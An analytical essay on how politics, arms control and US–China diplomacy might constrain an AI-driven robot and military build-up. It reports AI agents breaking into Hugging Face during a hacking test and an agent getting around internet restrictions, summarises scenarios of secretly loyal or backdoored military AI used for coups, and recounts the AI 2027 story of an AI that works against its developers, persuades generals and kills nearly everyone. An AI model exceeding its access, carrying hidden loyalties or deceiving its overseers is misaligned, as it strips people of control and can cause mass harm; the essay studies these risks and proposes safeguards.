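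A larger survey found similar unease in other countries, though nothing like a general refusal. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Respondents in every country gave their lowest average rating to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But that rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) An attacking system would probably have scored lower.

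People who objected to such weapons on principle rated the autonomous system lower. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI rated the system higher, and this association was about as strong. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people want their own side to have AI because they think it is dangerous, which would fit the Gallup result.

None of these surveys focused on soldiers or officers. Their opinions would matter more than the public's in a crisis, because an officer can refuse an order immediately, while a civilian who objects may have to wait a few years to vote.

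### What changes when machines do the obeying?

Officers can refuse only while the government needs them. Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that need. Rulers and plotters have always depended on soldiers to use force and on officials to run the state. These people sometimes refuse orders, and fear of refusal discourages many leaders from giving such orders. If machines did the same work and obeyed one person, that person would need very few willing helpers.

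Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order that military AI be made loyal to him. Someone who helps build the systems could secretly train them to serve him, and those systems might pass that loyalty on to others they help design. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup and hack other people's computers.

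A simple calculation shows how quickly human refusal could lose its force. Suppose machines supply a share $m$ of a country's fighting strength and all obey the ruler, while a share $f$ of the human soldiers turn against him. The ratio of his strength to theirs is

$$\frac{m + (1-m)(1-f)}{(1-m)f}.$$

If 60% of the soldiers rebel and there are no machines, the ruler has two-thirds of the rebels' strength. The sides are equal if machines supply a sixth of the military's total strength before the rebellion. If machines supply half, the ruler is 2.3 times as strong, and if they supply nine-tenths, he is nearly 16 times as strong. Even if every soldier rebelled, he would match them if machines supplied half of the total.

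If a human army stayed the same size while a robot force doubled every year, robots would go from a sixth of the combined force to nine-tenths in about five and a half years. Two years before reaching a sixth, they would make up only about 5%. Legislators and officers therefore have the most power over a robot force when it still looks too small to worry about.

The calculation is crude, because coups seldom come down to a battle. Soldiers try to guess which side will lose and avoid joining it, so even a modest number of loyal machines might persuade many of them not to rebel. But soldiers can also stop a ruler without fighting him by refusing to fire, as they did in Seoul, if his machines can't replace them that night. Flying drones couldn't fully replace them, for example, because they can kill legislators but can't carry them out of a building.

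Obedience also has some value for democracies. A robot would not loot, take revenge or join a mutiny, and it would carry out an elected government's lawful orders even if the generals disliked them. Human soldiers have overthrown many elected governments. The danger in a robot force comes from how few people might control it. A well-governed state could in principle control its robots more reliably than it now controls its army.

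### Could a few people really run a robot army?

The usual reply is that a robot army still needs people to repair the machines, charge their batteries, load their weapons and keep their communications working. The Ukrainian attack near Kharkiv used no infantry, but it still depended on many people behind the front. Technicians who refused to work could stop a robot army within weeks, perhaps days.

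Technicians' ability to refuse protects a country better against a long occupation than against a sudden coup. Robots that are already charged and armed could surround a parliament before the technicians knew what the mission was. The ruler would need the technicians again the next day, but by then many of them might think it safer to help.

Rival services are a stronger obstacle. An American president who controlled the Army's robots would still have to deal with the Navy, the Air Force and the National Guard, which may have their own robots. Many autocrats have kept several armed forces so that none could overthrow them, and the same division makes it hard for any one commander to seize control of them all. Greenberg Traurig expects the American services to keep most of the money and buying decisions for autonomous systems, which should preserve some of that division even if the new command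 goes ahead.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that a plotter would also have to trust the AI, because he couldn't easily use people to control it while it seized power for him. A reckless plotter might go ahead anyway and lose control of the machines.

The reply that robot forces still need technicians to maintain them is convincing for the forces of 2026, but it gets weaker as automation advances. A state whose robots could repair and supply one another could do without both technicians and soldiers. Rival armed services would still matter, as long as different people controlled their machines.

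### Would safeguards survive an emergency?

Davidson and his co-authors propose that military AI should obey the law instead of any individual, that no single person should control all of it, and that independent experts should check it for hidden loyalties. Each safeguard would help in normal times, but a ruler who wanted to escape them would probably declare an emergency first, and the Pentagon's directive already contains a waiver for urgent need. Courts may also excuse procedural violations. The Washington appeals court found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before excluding a supplier, but treated this as a harmless error.

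**Machines built to obey the law** would refuse to arrest legislators or fire on peaceful crowds. The Pentagon could accept this in principle, since it asked Anthropic only for lawful uses. But it would worry about mistakes, because a robot that mistook a lawful order for an unlawful one could get its own side killed. Emergencies also change what is lawful. The Insurrection Act, for example, lets an American president use troops at home in some circumstances, so a law-abiding robot might carry out an abusive order that a human soldier would refuse.

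A short list of acts forbidden to the machines would last longer than a general duty to obey the law. A ban on using force against the country's own legislature and courts would not limit the machines' use in a foreign war, so generals would have little reason to remove it. A ruler could still order engineers to retrain the machines, but that would take time and require people who could refuse or raise the alarm, at least until AI systems could do the retraining themselves.

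**Divided control** works only if it binds the country's leader. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone's consent. A rule that several officials must approve each robot operation would probably fail to bind the leader too, because in a fast war the government would say there was no time to ask them.

Separate forces would be harder to abolish. If the Army, the Navy and the state governors had robots from different makers, with different AI and different access codes, a president would have to take over each force in turn. No official would have to refuse an order during the takeover, because the forces would already be divided. Separate forces would cost more and find it harder to fight together, a problem the Pentagon's push for common software is meant to prevent.

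**Independent inspection** would have to happen before the emergency, since a government at war would probably keep outsiders away from its weapons. Any change to the software would also make an inspection out of date. Inspectors who answered to Congress would be safer than the Pentagon's own, because a defence secretary could not dismiss them. The secretary could still lock them out, but that would at least warn legislators and officers that something had changed, which would be useful if the robot force was still small enough for them to stop.

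## Could rival governments agree to hold back?

Shulman expects most political constraints to give way, but he makes an exception for an agreement among the great powers. He told 80,000 Hours that growth could slow significantly if they could limit the fear that one of them would suddenly gain a huge military advantage. The agreement would have to bind all of them, because a country that gave up robot industry on its own would fall behind. Shulman thinks such cooperation would be hard to achieve, though the size of the danger might increase the demand for it.

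He would also prefer governments to act late. In the second part of the interview, he told 80,000 Hours that extra time is most useful when AI is about to automate its own improvement, because engineers might then have two years instead of two months to make it safe. The evidence of danger would be clearer by then, and a voluntary pause now might use up the political support for a later one. But inspectors need to know how many chips and robots each side has, and they would have very little time to count them if they started in the middle of a race.

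### Why two cautious states might both build

Suppose that two equally strong states each decide whether to build up or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The scores in this table are invented, with A's score first:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A builds** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

States A and B both prefer mutual restraint to a race, which is expensive and might end with machines that nobody controls. But A scores higher by building, whether or not B builds. If B holds back, A gets 8 by building instead of 6, and if B builds, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back.

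Inspection can change the answer. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat early with probability $p$, and the other state then builds too, so that each gets 2. A state that cheats on a rival that is holding back can expect

$$2p + 8(1-p) = 8 - 6p.$$

This is less than 6 if $p$ is above one third, so cheating can be the worse choice even if inspectors miss a good deal of it. Inspections do not remove the temptation to race, though, because a state that is sure its rival will cheat still does better by building. The two sides therefore also need some confidence in each other's intentions.

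The inspectors also have to be quick. If one government breaks the agreement and doubles its robots every $T$ months, and its rival takes $d$ months to notice and respond, the cheat will have $2^{d/T}$ times as many robots by then. A six-month delay gives it 41% more robots if they double yearly, and 64 times as many if they double monthly. Inspection could therefore work at the growth rates that today's technology allows and fail at the rates Shulman expects later.

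Governments would also be more likely to hold back if they expected to gain less from building alone. If nuclear weapons would stop a lone builder from dictating to its rival, the 8 in the table might fall to 5, and a state that expected its rival to hold back would then do the same, even without inspectors. Fear of losing control of AI has a similar effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that humans would more likely than not lose control of AI under present race conditions. A government that thought a lone build-up had a 50% chance of ending in disaster, with a score of 0, would value it at 4 and so have a selfish reason to accept a deal.

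### What inspectors could see

Satellites can photograph power stations, steel mills and large factories, which take long enough to build for a rival to notice and complain. Large data centres are also easy to find, because they need so much power and cooling. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

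Progress in software is much harder to see, because a better training method can fit on a memory stick and the building where someone invented it looks the same as before. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose limiting the number of calculations in a training run, tracking AI chips, checking what the chips are doing, and banning dangerous research by law. Article IX of a related draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, would place international auditors inside some high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Governments might refuse to let the auditors in, partly because they could learn many commercial and military secrets.

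Military use of civilian robots is also hard to detect. A robot that loads crates can load shells, and a software update could change its job overnight. Inspectors visiting a warehouse could count the robots but not tell which ones would be used in war. A limit on the total number of robots would therefore be much easier to check than a ban on military ones.

Humanoids would be easier to count than drones. An agency could count the gear reducers for humanoid joints at the factories that make them, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Small drones do not need reducers, and nobody could inspect every workshop that might build drones.

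### Battleships and missiles

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited weapons that rivals could count. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 315,000 tons. It also stopped most new construction of such ships for ten years. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, and the battleship race ended. But navies turned to heavy cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Many Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, was free of the limits by the end of 1936, and the next year secretly began the largest battleship ever built. The treaty restrained battleships for about fourteen years, and it failed because Japan no longer wanted it, even though ships were still as easy to count.

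In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The superpowers did not limit their arsenals until 1972. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of a proposal for AI, argues that the Baruch Plan "wasn't hopelessly far from working", but admits that the long wait for a real agreement is a bad sign. If robots doubled in number every year, an agreement that took 26 years would come too late.

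In 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for thirteen years. That arrangement is the best precedent for inspecting robot factories. The agreement ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

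Advocates of an AI treaty also often cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that it has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. But it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while nearly everyone else promised not to get any. The treaty is good evidence that great powers can restrain smaller states, including a small regulatory haven, but much weaker evidence that they can restrain each other.

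### Could a threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no signed agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and quiet tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each state would expect this response, none would try to dominate the others.

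The threat lowers the lone builder's payoff of 8 in the table. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals can already carry it out, but that keeping the arrangement stable takes care. They want governments to tell one another which acts would provoke which response. They also want new data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and enough openness about what happens inside them to keep rivals from attacking in panic.

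The threat to attack a rival's AI project has several weaknesses. A dangerous training run is harder to recognize than a missile launch because it looks much like a harmless one from outside, so a state might attack too late or attack the wrong project. Carrying out the threat also means striking first on the basis of a guess, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on a promise to retaliate after an attack. A state that expected its cyberweapons to stop working soon would have a reason to use them now.

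The damage from sabotage might not last. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. An AI company can keep copies of its model in many places, so saboteurs might delay it by only a few months. Bombing could do more, as Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres showed, but the Gulf states, unlike China, have no nuclear weapons. A president who threatened to bomb a data centre in China would have to consider how China might retaliate, so Beijing might conclude that he was bluffing.

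Sabotage would also be a poor way to stop an industrial explosion that had already begun, because a robot industry would have thousands of factories and could repair them. German aircraft production rose from about 15,600 in 1942 to nearly 40,000 in 1944, despite heavy Allied bombing. Saboteurs would have a far better chance of preventing the build-up by delaying the AI meant to run the factories, since a training run depends on a few buildings.

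### AI 2040: Plan A

The team behind AI 2027 published a plan in July 2026 that relies on consent. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours, it rests on four principles:

- AI systems may not improve AI at runaway speed. Progress pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms the best human experts, to give researchers time to make it safe.
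- Companies publish what they do in their research data centres, while those that serve customers stay private.
- Companies in several countries may catch up with the leaders.
- Each side can destroy the other's new computing power if the deal collapses. It might hold a kill switch, or the new data centres might be within its easy reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

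Plan A would mainly slow software progress, preventing a fast software takeoff but permitting an industrial explosion at close to the pace that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. Under the plan, output grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments then cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The continued growth probably makes the deal easier to sell, since both governments could still become much richer. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that the main alternative, a nearly complete pause, would probably be less stable because growth would be so much slower.

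#### Robots and weapons

The plan does limit robots, according to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*. AI-run industry would have to stay in special economic zones and be monitored in a similar way to the data centres. Production of robots and computing power could grow no more than fourfold a year. The United States would be limited to 80 million robots in 2032, and companies' demand for more would push the price of a permit for one robot to about $200,000.

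This limit is generous, since fourfold growth is two doublings a year and 80 million robots is well above the 51.2 million in the earlier illustration. The $200,000 permit price would also deter few buyers at first. On Davidson and Hadshar's figures, a $100,000 robot does $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself and its permit in 15 months. Eighty million permits would be worth $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American. That makes the $45,000 dividend that the plan pays citizens in 2032 seem more plausible, provided robots are still worth that much when there are so many.

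Neither the review nor 80,000 Hours' summary mentions a separate limit on weapons. If military robots counted towards the cap, each one would leave room for one fewer factory robot, but 80 million is enough for a large army as well as factories. Whether drones counted would matter even more, and the reviewer expects serious disputes over the definition of a robot. Under the proposal, if the deal collapsed, the robots would destroy themselves or the other side would bomb them. The reviewer reasonably doubts that either method would be reliable, since a government planning to break the deal would first try to disable the self-destruct mechanism.

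#### Cheating and bargaining

The plan's defenders are confident that secret AI projects would be weak. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that, even with good preparation, a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal AI systems for its research, because monitors would watch how people used them. The estimate depends on how many chips a state could hide, which nobody knows yet.

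Agreeing on terms may be harder than preventing cheating. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification cannot settle who ends up with more power. The AI 2040 plan would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would find those concessions the hardest to accept. If the deal preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would see it as an attempt to contain China.

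Robots raise the same problem in reverse, because China is ahead. *Plan A by AI 2040* says there is no obvious way to divide the cap. Dividing it by population would give China about four times as many robots as the United States, and dividing it by the number of industrial robots each country installed in 2024 would give China nearly nine times as many. Dividing it by the size of each economy would give the United States about one and a half times as many as China. The reviewer would leave robots out of the main deal for a year or two. But the two countries might make more progress by negotiating over algorithms and robots together, with the United States offering algorithms in exchange for China accepting a smaller share of the robots. The naval powers made a similar bargain in 1922, when Japan accepted fewer battleships and the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify most of their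 bases in the western Pacific.

A deal that failed might leave everyone worse off. The review quotes Tom Davidson's warning that computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so any new race would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. The provisions for destroying new data centres are meant to solve this, but they work only if both sides are still willing to use them.

The plan itself puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese AI progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. That may be true of software, but limiting American robot production would only increase China's lead.

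### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to limit anything they could build. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. It was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The leaders also agreed on a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents.

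The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out modest aims for the dialogue on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a news report in Brazil's Veja, says officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

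During the visit, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But he also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Xi sounds more open to a deal, but China is behind in AI software and so has less to lose from limits on it.

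The most relevant promise came a day later, when Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This promise goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

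The agreement would still do little to stop a robot force, mainly because it covers how armies use machines and leaves each side free to build as many as it likes. Even its terms on use are unclear. Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, and the Chinese account that Rediff quotes is vaguer, stating only that AI should remain under human control. Nobody has defined a "major" action, so a general could approve an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, and both governments could say that a human had been involved. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon already anticipates such autonomy.

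Computer chips remain a source of conflict, and Bessent said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. Still, they met three times in 2026, and governments that meet this often could negotiate quickly if an accident frightened them both.

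### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but by the end of 2025 they had not produced a treaty. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Most countries want rules, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on the subject. One of its committees backed another resolution by 156 to 5 in November 2025, but the United States and Russia, two of the countries buying the most drones, voted against it.

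China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. In 2022 it told the Geneva talks that an unacceptable weapon's characteristics included being impossible to switch off and learning to do things its makers did not expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would lose nothing by banning it.

The Geneva group had until a review conference in November 2026 to propose the elements of an agreement. Under the consensus rule, the United States or Russia could block any proposal at that conference. Supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, or negotiate a treaty among themselves, as other governments did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and several European members left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia.

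Even a strict treaty would apply only to weapons. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, treats efforts to control military AI separately from efforts to limit the dangers of civilian AI, but a robot industry falls under both. A state could obey a ban on autonomous weapons while building factories, power stations and millions of unarmed robots, then arm the robots within weeks if it left the treaty.

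## How much would political delay slow a fast takeoff?

Permits, budgets and international limits could delay the factories that a robot build-up needs. How much they would slow a fast physical takeoff depends on whether the delay happens once or recurs. A one-off delay would make the build-up start later without changing its pace afterwards, while a delay at every doubling would limit how fast the number of robots can grow.

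### One-off and recurring delays

In the earlier robot illustration, a country starts with 100,000 robots, the first doubling takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Nine doublings take 5.25 years. Suppose politics adds one delay of $L$ years at the start and another $D$ years at every doubling. Then $N$ doublings take

$$t_N = L + \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(T_n + D\right),$$

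where $T_n$ is the time that doubling number $n$ would take without politics. The results are illustrations, not forecasts:

| Political delay | Length of ninth doubling | Time for 9 doublings (51.2 million robots) | Time for 18 doublings (26 billion robots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 5.25 years | 5.9 years |
| Two years, once | 3 months | 7.25 years | 7.9 years |
| Three months at each doubling | 6 months | 7.5 years | 10.4 years |
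| One year at each doubling | 15 months | 14.25 years | 23.9 years |

After nine doublings, a single two-year delay and a three-month delay at each doubling have cost about the same. After eighteen they are two and a half years apart. (The last column only shows the trend, since the final doublings would take eleven days each without politics.)

The recurring delay slows growth more in the end because it does not shrink as the robots improve. Better robots can cut the building time from a year to a month to a day, but if every doubling also needs three months of approvals, no doubling can take less than three months. Growth then stops accelerating and approaches a steady rate. That rate can still be very fast, since doubling every three months is a 16-fold increase in a year. Even a one-year delay at each doubling would allow growth close to the yearly doubling that Plan A permits.

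A country racing a rival would rank these delays differently. After 5.25 years, a rival with no delay has 51.2 million robots. A country that waited two years at the start has about 1.1 million, while one that waits three months at each doubling has 3.2 million. The country that waits at each doubling will reach 51.2 million later than the one that waited at the start, but it has nearly three times as many robots when the rival might attack.

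Political delay also matters less if robots multiply slowly. If the first doubling takes three years instead of one, nine doublings take 15.75 years instead of 5.25, and a two-year delay adds 13% instead of 38%. That 10.5-year difference is larger than any of the delays in the table. The engineering estimate therefore matters at least as much as politics for predicting when a large robot force could exist.

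Many real constraints recur. Congress votes on the defence budget once a year, so even if it doubled the money for robots every time, the Pentagon's purchases could double only once a year at constant prices. An agency with a fixed staff could limit growth more tightly. If it could approve factories for only 5 million more robots a year, the number would grow linearly and take at least ten years to reach 51.2 million.

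Builders can avoid some of the wait by applying for the next factory's permits while they build the current one. A special economic zone, where the government suspends ordinary rules, would remove much more of it. Legislators would argue about the zone once, and factories inside it would then not need individual permits. A government that wanted a fast build-up would therefore have good reason to create one.

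### Software could run far ahead of machines

Permits and budgets constrain factories much more than they constrain an intelligence explosion, because a company can try a better training method on chips it has already paid for and connected to the grid. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says that better algorithms account for about half of the growth in AI since 2020. He expects AI researchers to get from human level to superintelligence in about a year by improving algorithms, without new factories. There would then be superintelligent AI in a data centre, but the rest of the world would be unchanged.

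80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that people who expect a fast software takeoff think it might last 3 to 12 months, while growth driven by chips and robots might accelerate over 5 to 20 years. The article cites Tom Davidson's estimate that automated research would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one. Better algorithms have recently let the same chips run about three times as many AI models each year. At that rate, three years of progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million.

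This depends on whether doubling the research makes the algorithms at least twice as good. If it does, each improvement leads to a larger one; otherwise, progress slows down. The condition is disputed, and 80,000 Hours accepts that past data leave both possibilities open. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, so a government that blocked new data centres and chip plants would still have some effect on software.

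But if software took off while politics kept robots at their 2026 numbers, digital workers would far outnumber robots. Makers shipped a little over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of that year, or about one for every 7,000 of the 270 million digital workers. At some point more thinking would be of little use. 80,000 Hours imagines everyone having the equivalent of 100 PhDs to check every small decision, at which point another chip would earn less than it cost to make.

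A state in this position would still be dangerous. Its AI could break into computers, read intercepted messages and design weapons. In one ending of AI 2027, American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese AI progress by 40% in February 2028, before the new robot factories are running. AI could also direct human workers, including those in drone workshops. But the state would still need people to mine copper, repair power lines and occupy territory, and those people could refuse. Their ability to refuse may be the most valuable thing that political delay could preserve.

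Delaying robot production would set a country back by less than the length of the delay if AI designed better robots in the meantime. Suppose that after two years a new design halves every doubling time in the illustration. A country that started at once would then reach 51.2 million robots in about 3.6 years, and one that waited two years would reach that number in about 4.6. The two-year delay sets the country back only one year because the late starter goes through the early doublings at the faster rate. A country that delayed its factories but kept improving its software could therefore see a more sudden build-up when the delay ended.

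### The training pauses of 2026

Companies can pause software work too, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of theirs in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

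OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause all other training of its most capable models and other work in which the models used tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

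The two-week pause was short even by the standards of AI. AI 2027 cites a finding that the length of coding tasks AI can handle had doubled every four months since 2024. At that pace, stopping all progress for two weeks would lose little more than a tenth of a doubling, and OpenAI stopped only part of its work. The same pause would lose far more during an intelligence explosion. At one point in AI 2027, the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so pausing for two weeks would lose two years of progress at the old rate.

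These pauses are weak evidence about political constraints because they were voluntary. They do show that a few executives can stop a training run much faster than a planning authority can decide on a factory. But the executives can restart it just as fast, and one company's pause does not bind its competitors. Alexander similarly thinks a fast software takeoff would leave no time for new safety laws or a popular campaign, so the outcome would depend on leaders and staff inside the companies.

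The scenario shows how a rival might discourage such a pause. OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using an AI it suspects of working against the company, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In the "race" ending, a committee votes to keep using the AI, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a weaker, more transparent AI, loses its lead for a while, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028, only about four months later than in the "race" ending.

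### The robot build-up in AI 2027

Robots follow the software quickly in both endings:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Special economic zones | The United States and China create them in 2028 | Both announce them in February 2028, and they are running by May |
| Robot output | A million a month by the end of 2028 | A million a month projected for mid-2028 |
| Military use | By 2029, insect-sized drones and new missile interceptors | By May 2028, a robot army still much smaller than human armies |
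| Agreement to end the arms race | 2029 | July 2028 |
| By 2030 | Robots fill the zones and the AI kills nearly everyone | Robots have been common since 2029 |

Oddly, the slowdown ending projects the faster build-up. Its delay affects the AI, and the robot factories make up the time.

AI 2027 bases its estimate of a million robots a month on car production. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so the scenario assumes that converting 10% of the plants would yield about 100,000 robots a month. AI watches workers through cameras, tells them how to install each machine and follows up with every supplier by phone. AI 2027 assumes that this conversion would go about five times as fast as in the Second World War. In the race ending, a fully independent robot economy would take about a year to double, and trade with the ordinary economy would shorten that time.

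The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year, while Denain and Rivière thought that 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible only by the end of 2030. The scenario reaches its figure about two years earlier, though the two figures are not directly comparable because it also counts vehicles and specialised factory equipment, much of which cannot move. Alexander compares the build-up with Willow Run, the Ford bomber plant that was producing a plane an hour three years after the government asked for it, and says he is sceptical that superintelligence could do the same in one year.

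The build-up also depends on several political assumptions:

1. Both governments waive ordinary rules within months. The slowdown ending allows about three months from announcing the zones to running them, and nobody successfully challenges them in court.
2. Competing companies give way. In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government power over private industry, to sell most of five rivals' computing power to OpenBrain. A note in AI 2027 explains that the rivals accept token payments and do not sue, in return for a place in the project.
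3. The money arrives without a fight in Congress. OpenBrain can buy factories with its own shares, and in the race ending Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. The Pentagon also gets the first claim on robots in the slowdown ending, though the story never explains who votes the money to pay for them.
4. Public anger does not stop construction. A leaked memo in October 2027 sets off a massive backlash, and by March 2028 in the slowdown ending most voters want AI to stop. The candidates promise to be tough on OpenBrain but also to win the race with China.
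5. Generals accept weapons that act without people. In the race ending, AI convinces them that China is building terrifying weapons, and Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing.
6. Neither country attacks the other's data centres or factories, although China considers war.

The fifth assumption is the easiest to accept, given how far the Pentagon's own targeting doctrine had moved by 2026. The second looks doubtful, because Anthropic went to court over exclusion from Pentagon contracts, and a company about to lose most of its chips would have a much stronger reason to sue. The offer of a place in the project might still persuade some companies not to.

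The first assumption matters most because the zones remove the need for permits from every later doubling. If creating the zones took two years longer, the race ending would reach a million robots a month at the end of 2030 instead of the end of 2028. The gap between superintelligence and mass production of robots would grow from one year to three. If each expansion of the zones then needed another year of negotiation, a robot economy that could double in one year would take two years to do so. Neither delay would change the arrival of superintelligence in December 2027.

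Alexander expects governments to remove obstacles to automation because a country that holds back will fall behind. He imagines full automation giving growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation giving 25%, and says that a delay of more than about a year would amount to "slow-motion national suicide". His numbers do not support such strong language. If two countries start equal, the faster one's economy is 20% larger after one year and about two and a half times as large after five. That would frighten any government, but a country with nuclear weapons could probably survive being that far behind. A cautious government could tolerate a delay of a year or two, if it could be sure the delay would end.

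### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay AI as Normal Technology in April 2025, the same month AI 2027 came out. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They argue that in important work, people have to test a system in real conditions before they can rely on it, and that its mistakes are harmful.

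AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the team behind AI 2027, quotes some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence. The two looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk of crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to improve because each round of testing had to be safe before the next could be larger.

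If they are right, the delay recurs, because every new use of AI needs its own testing and its own changes to rules and working habits. A robot industry would go through this in mines, chemical plants, building sites and many other workplaces, and experience in one would only partly help in the next. AI 2027, by contrast, assumes that governments can overcome political resistance in one step, by creating the zones.

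The AI Futures Project argues that the speed of a takeoff depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. It thinks the most important users are AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, and superintelligent AI could later help to reduce bureaucratic delays elsewhere.

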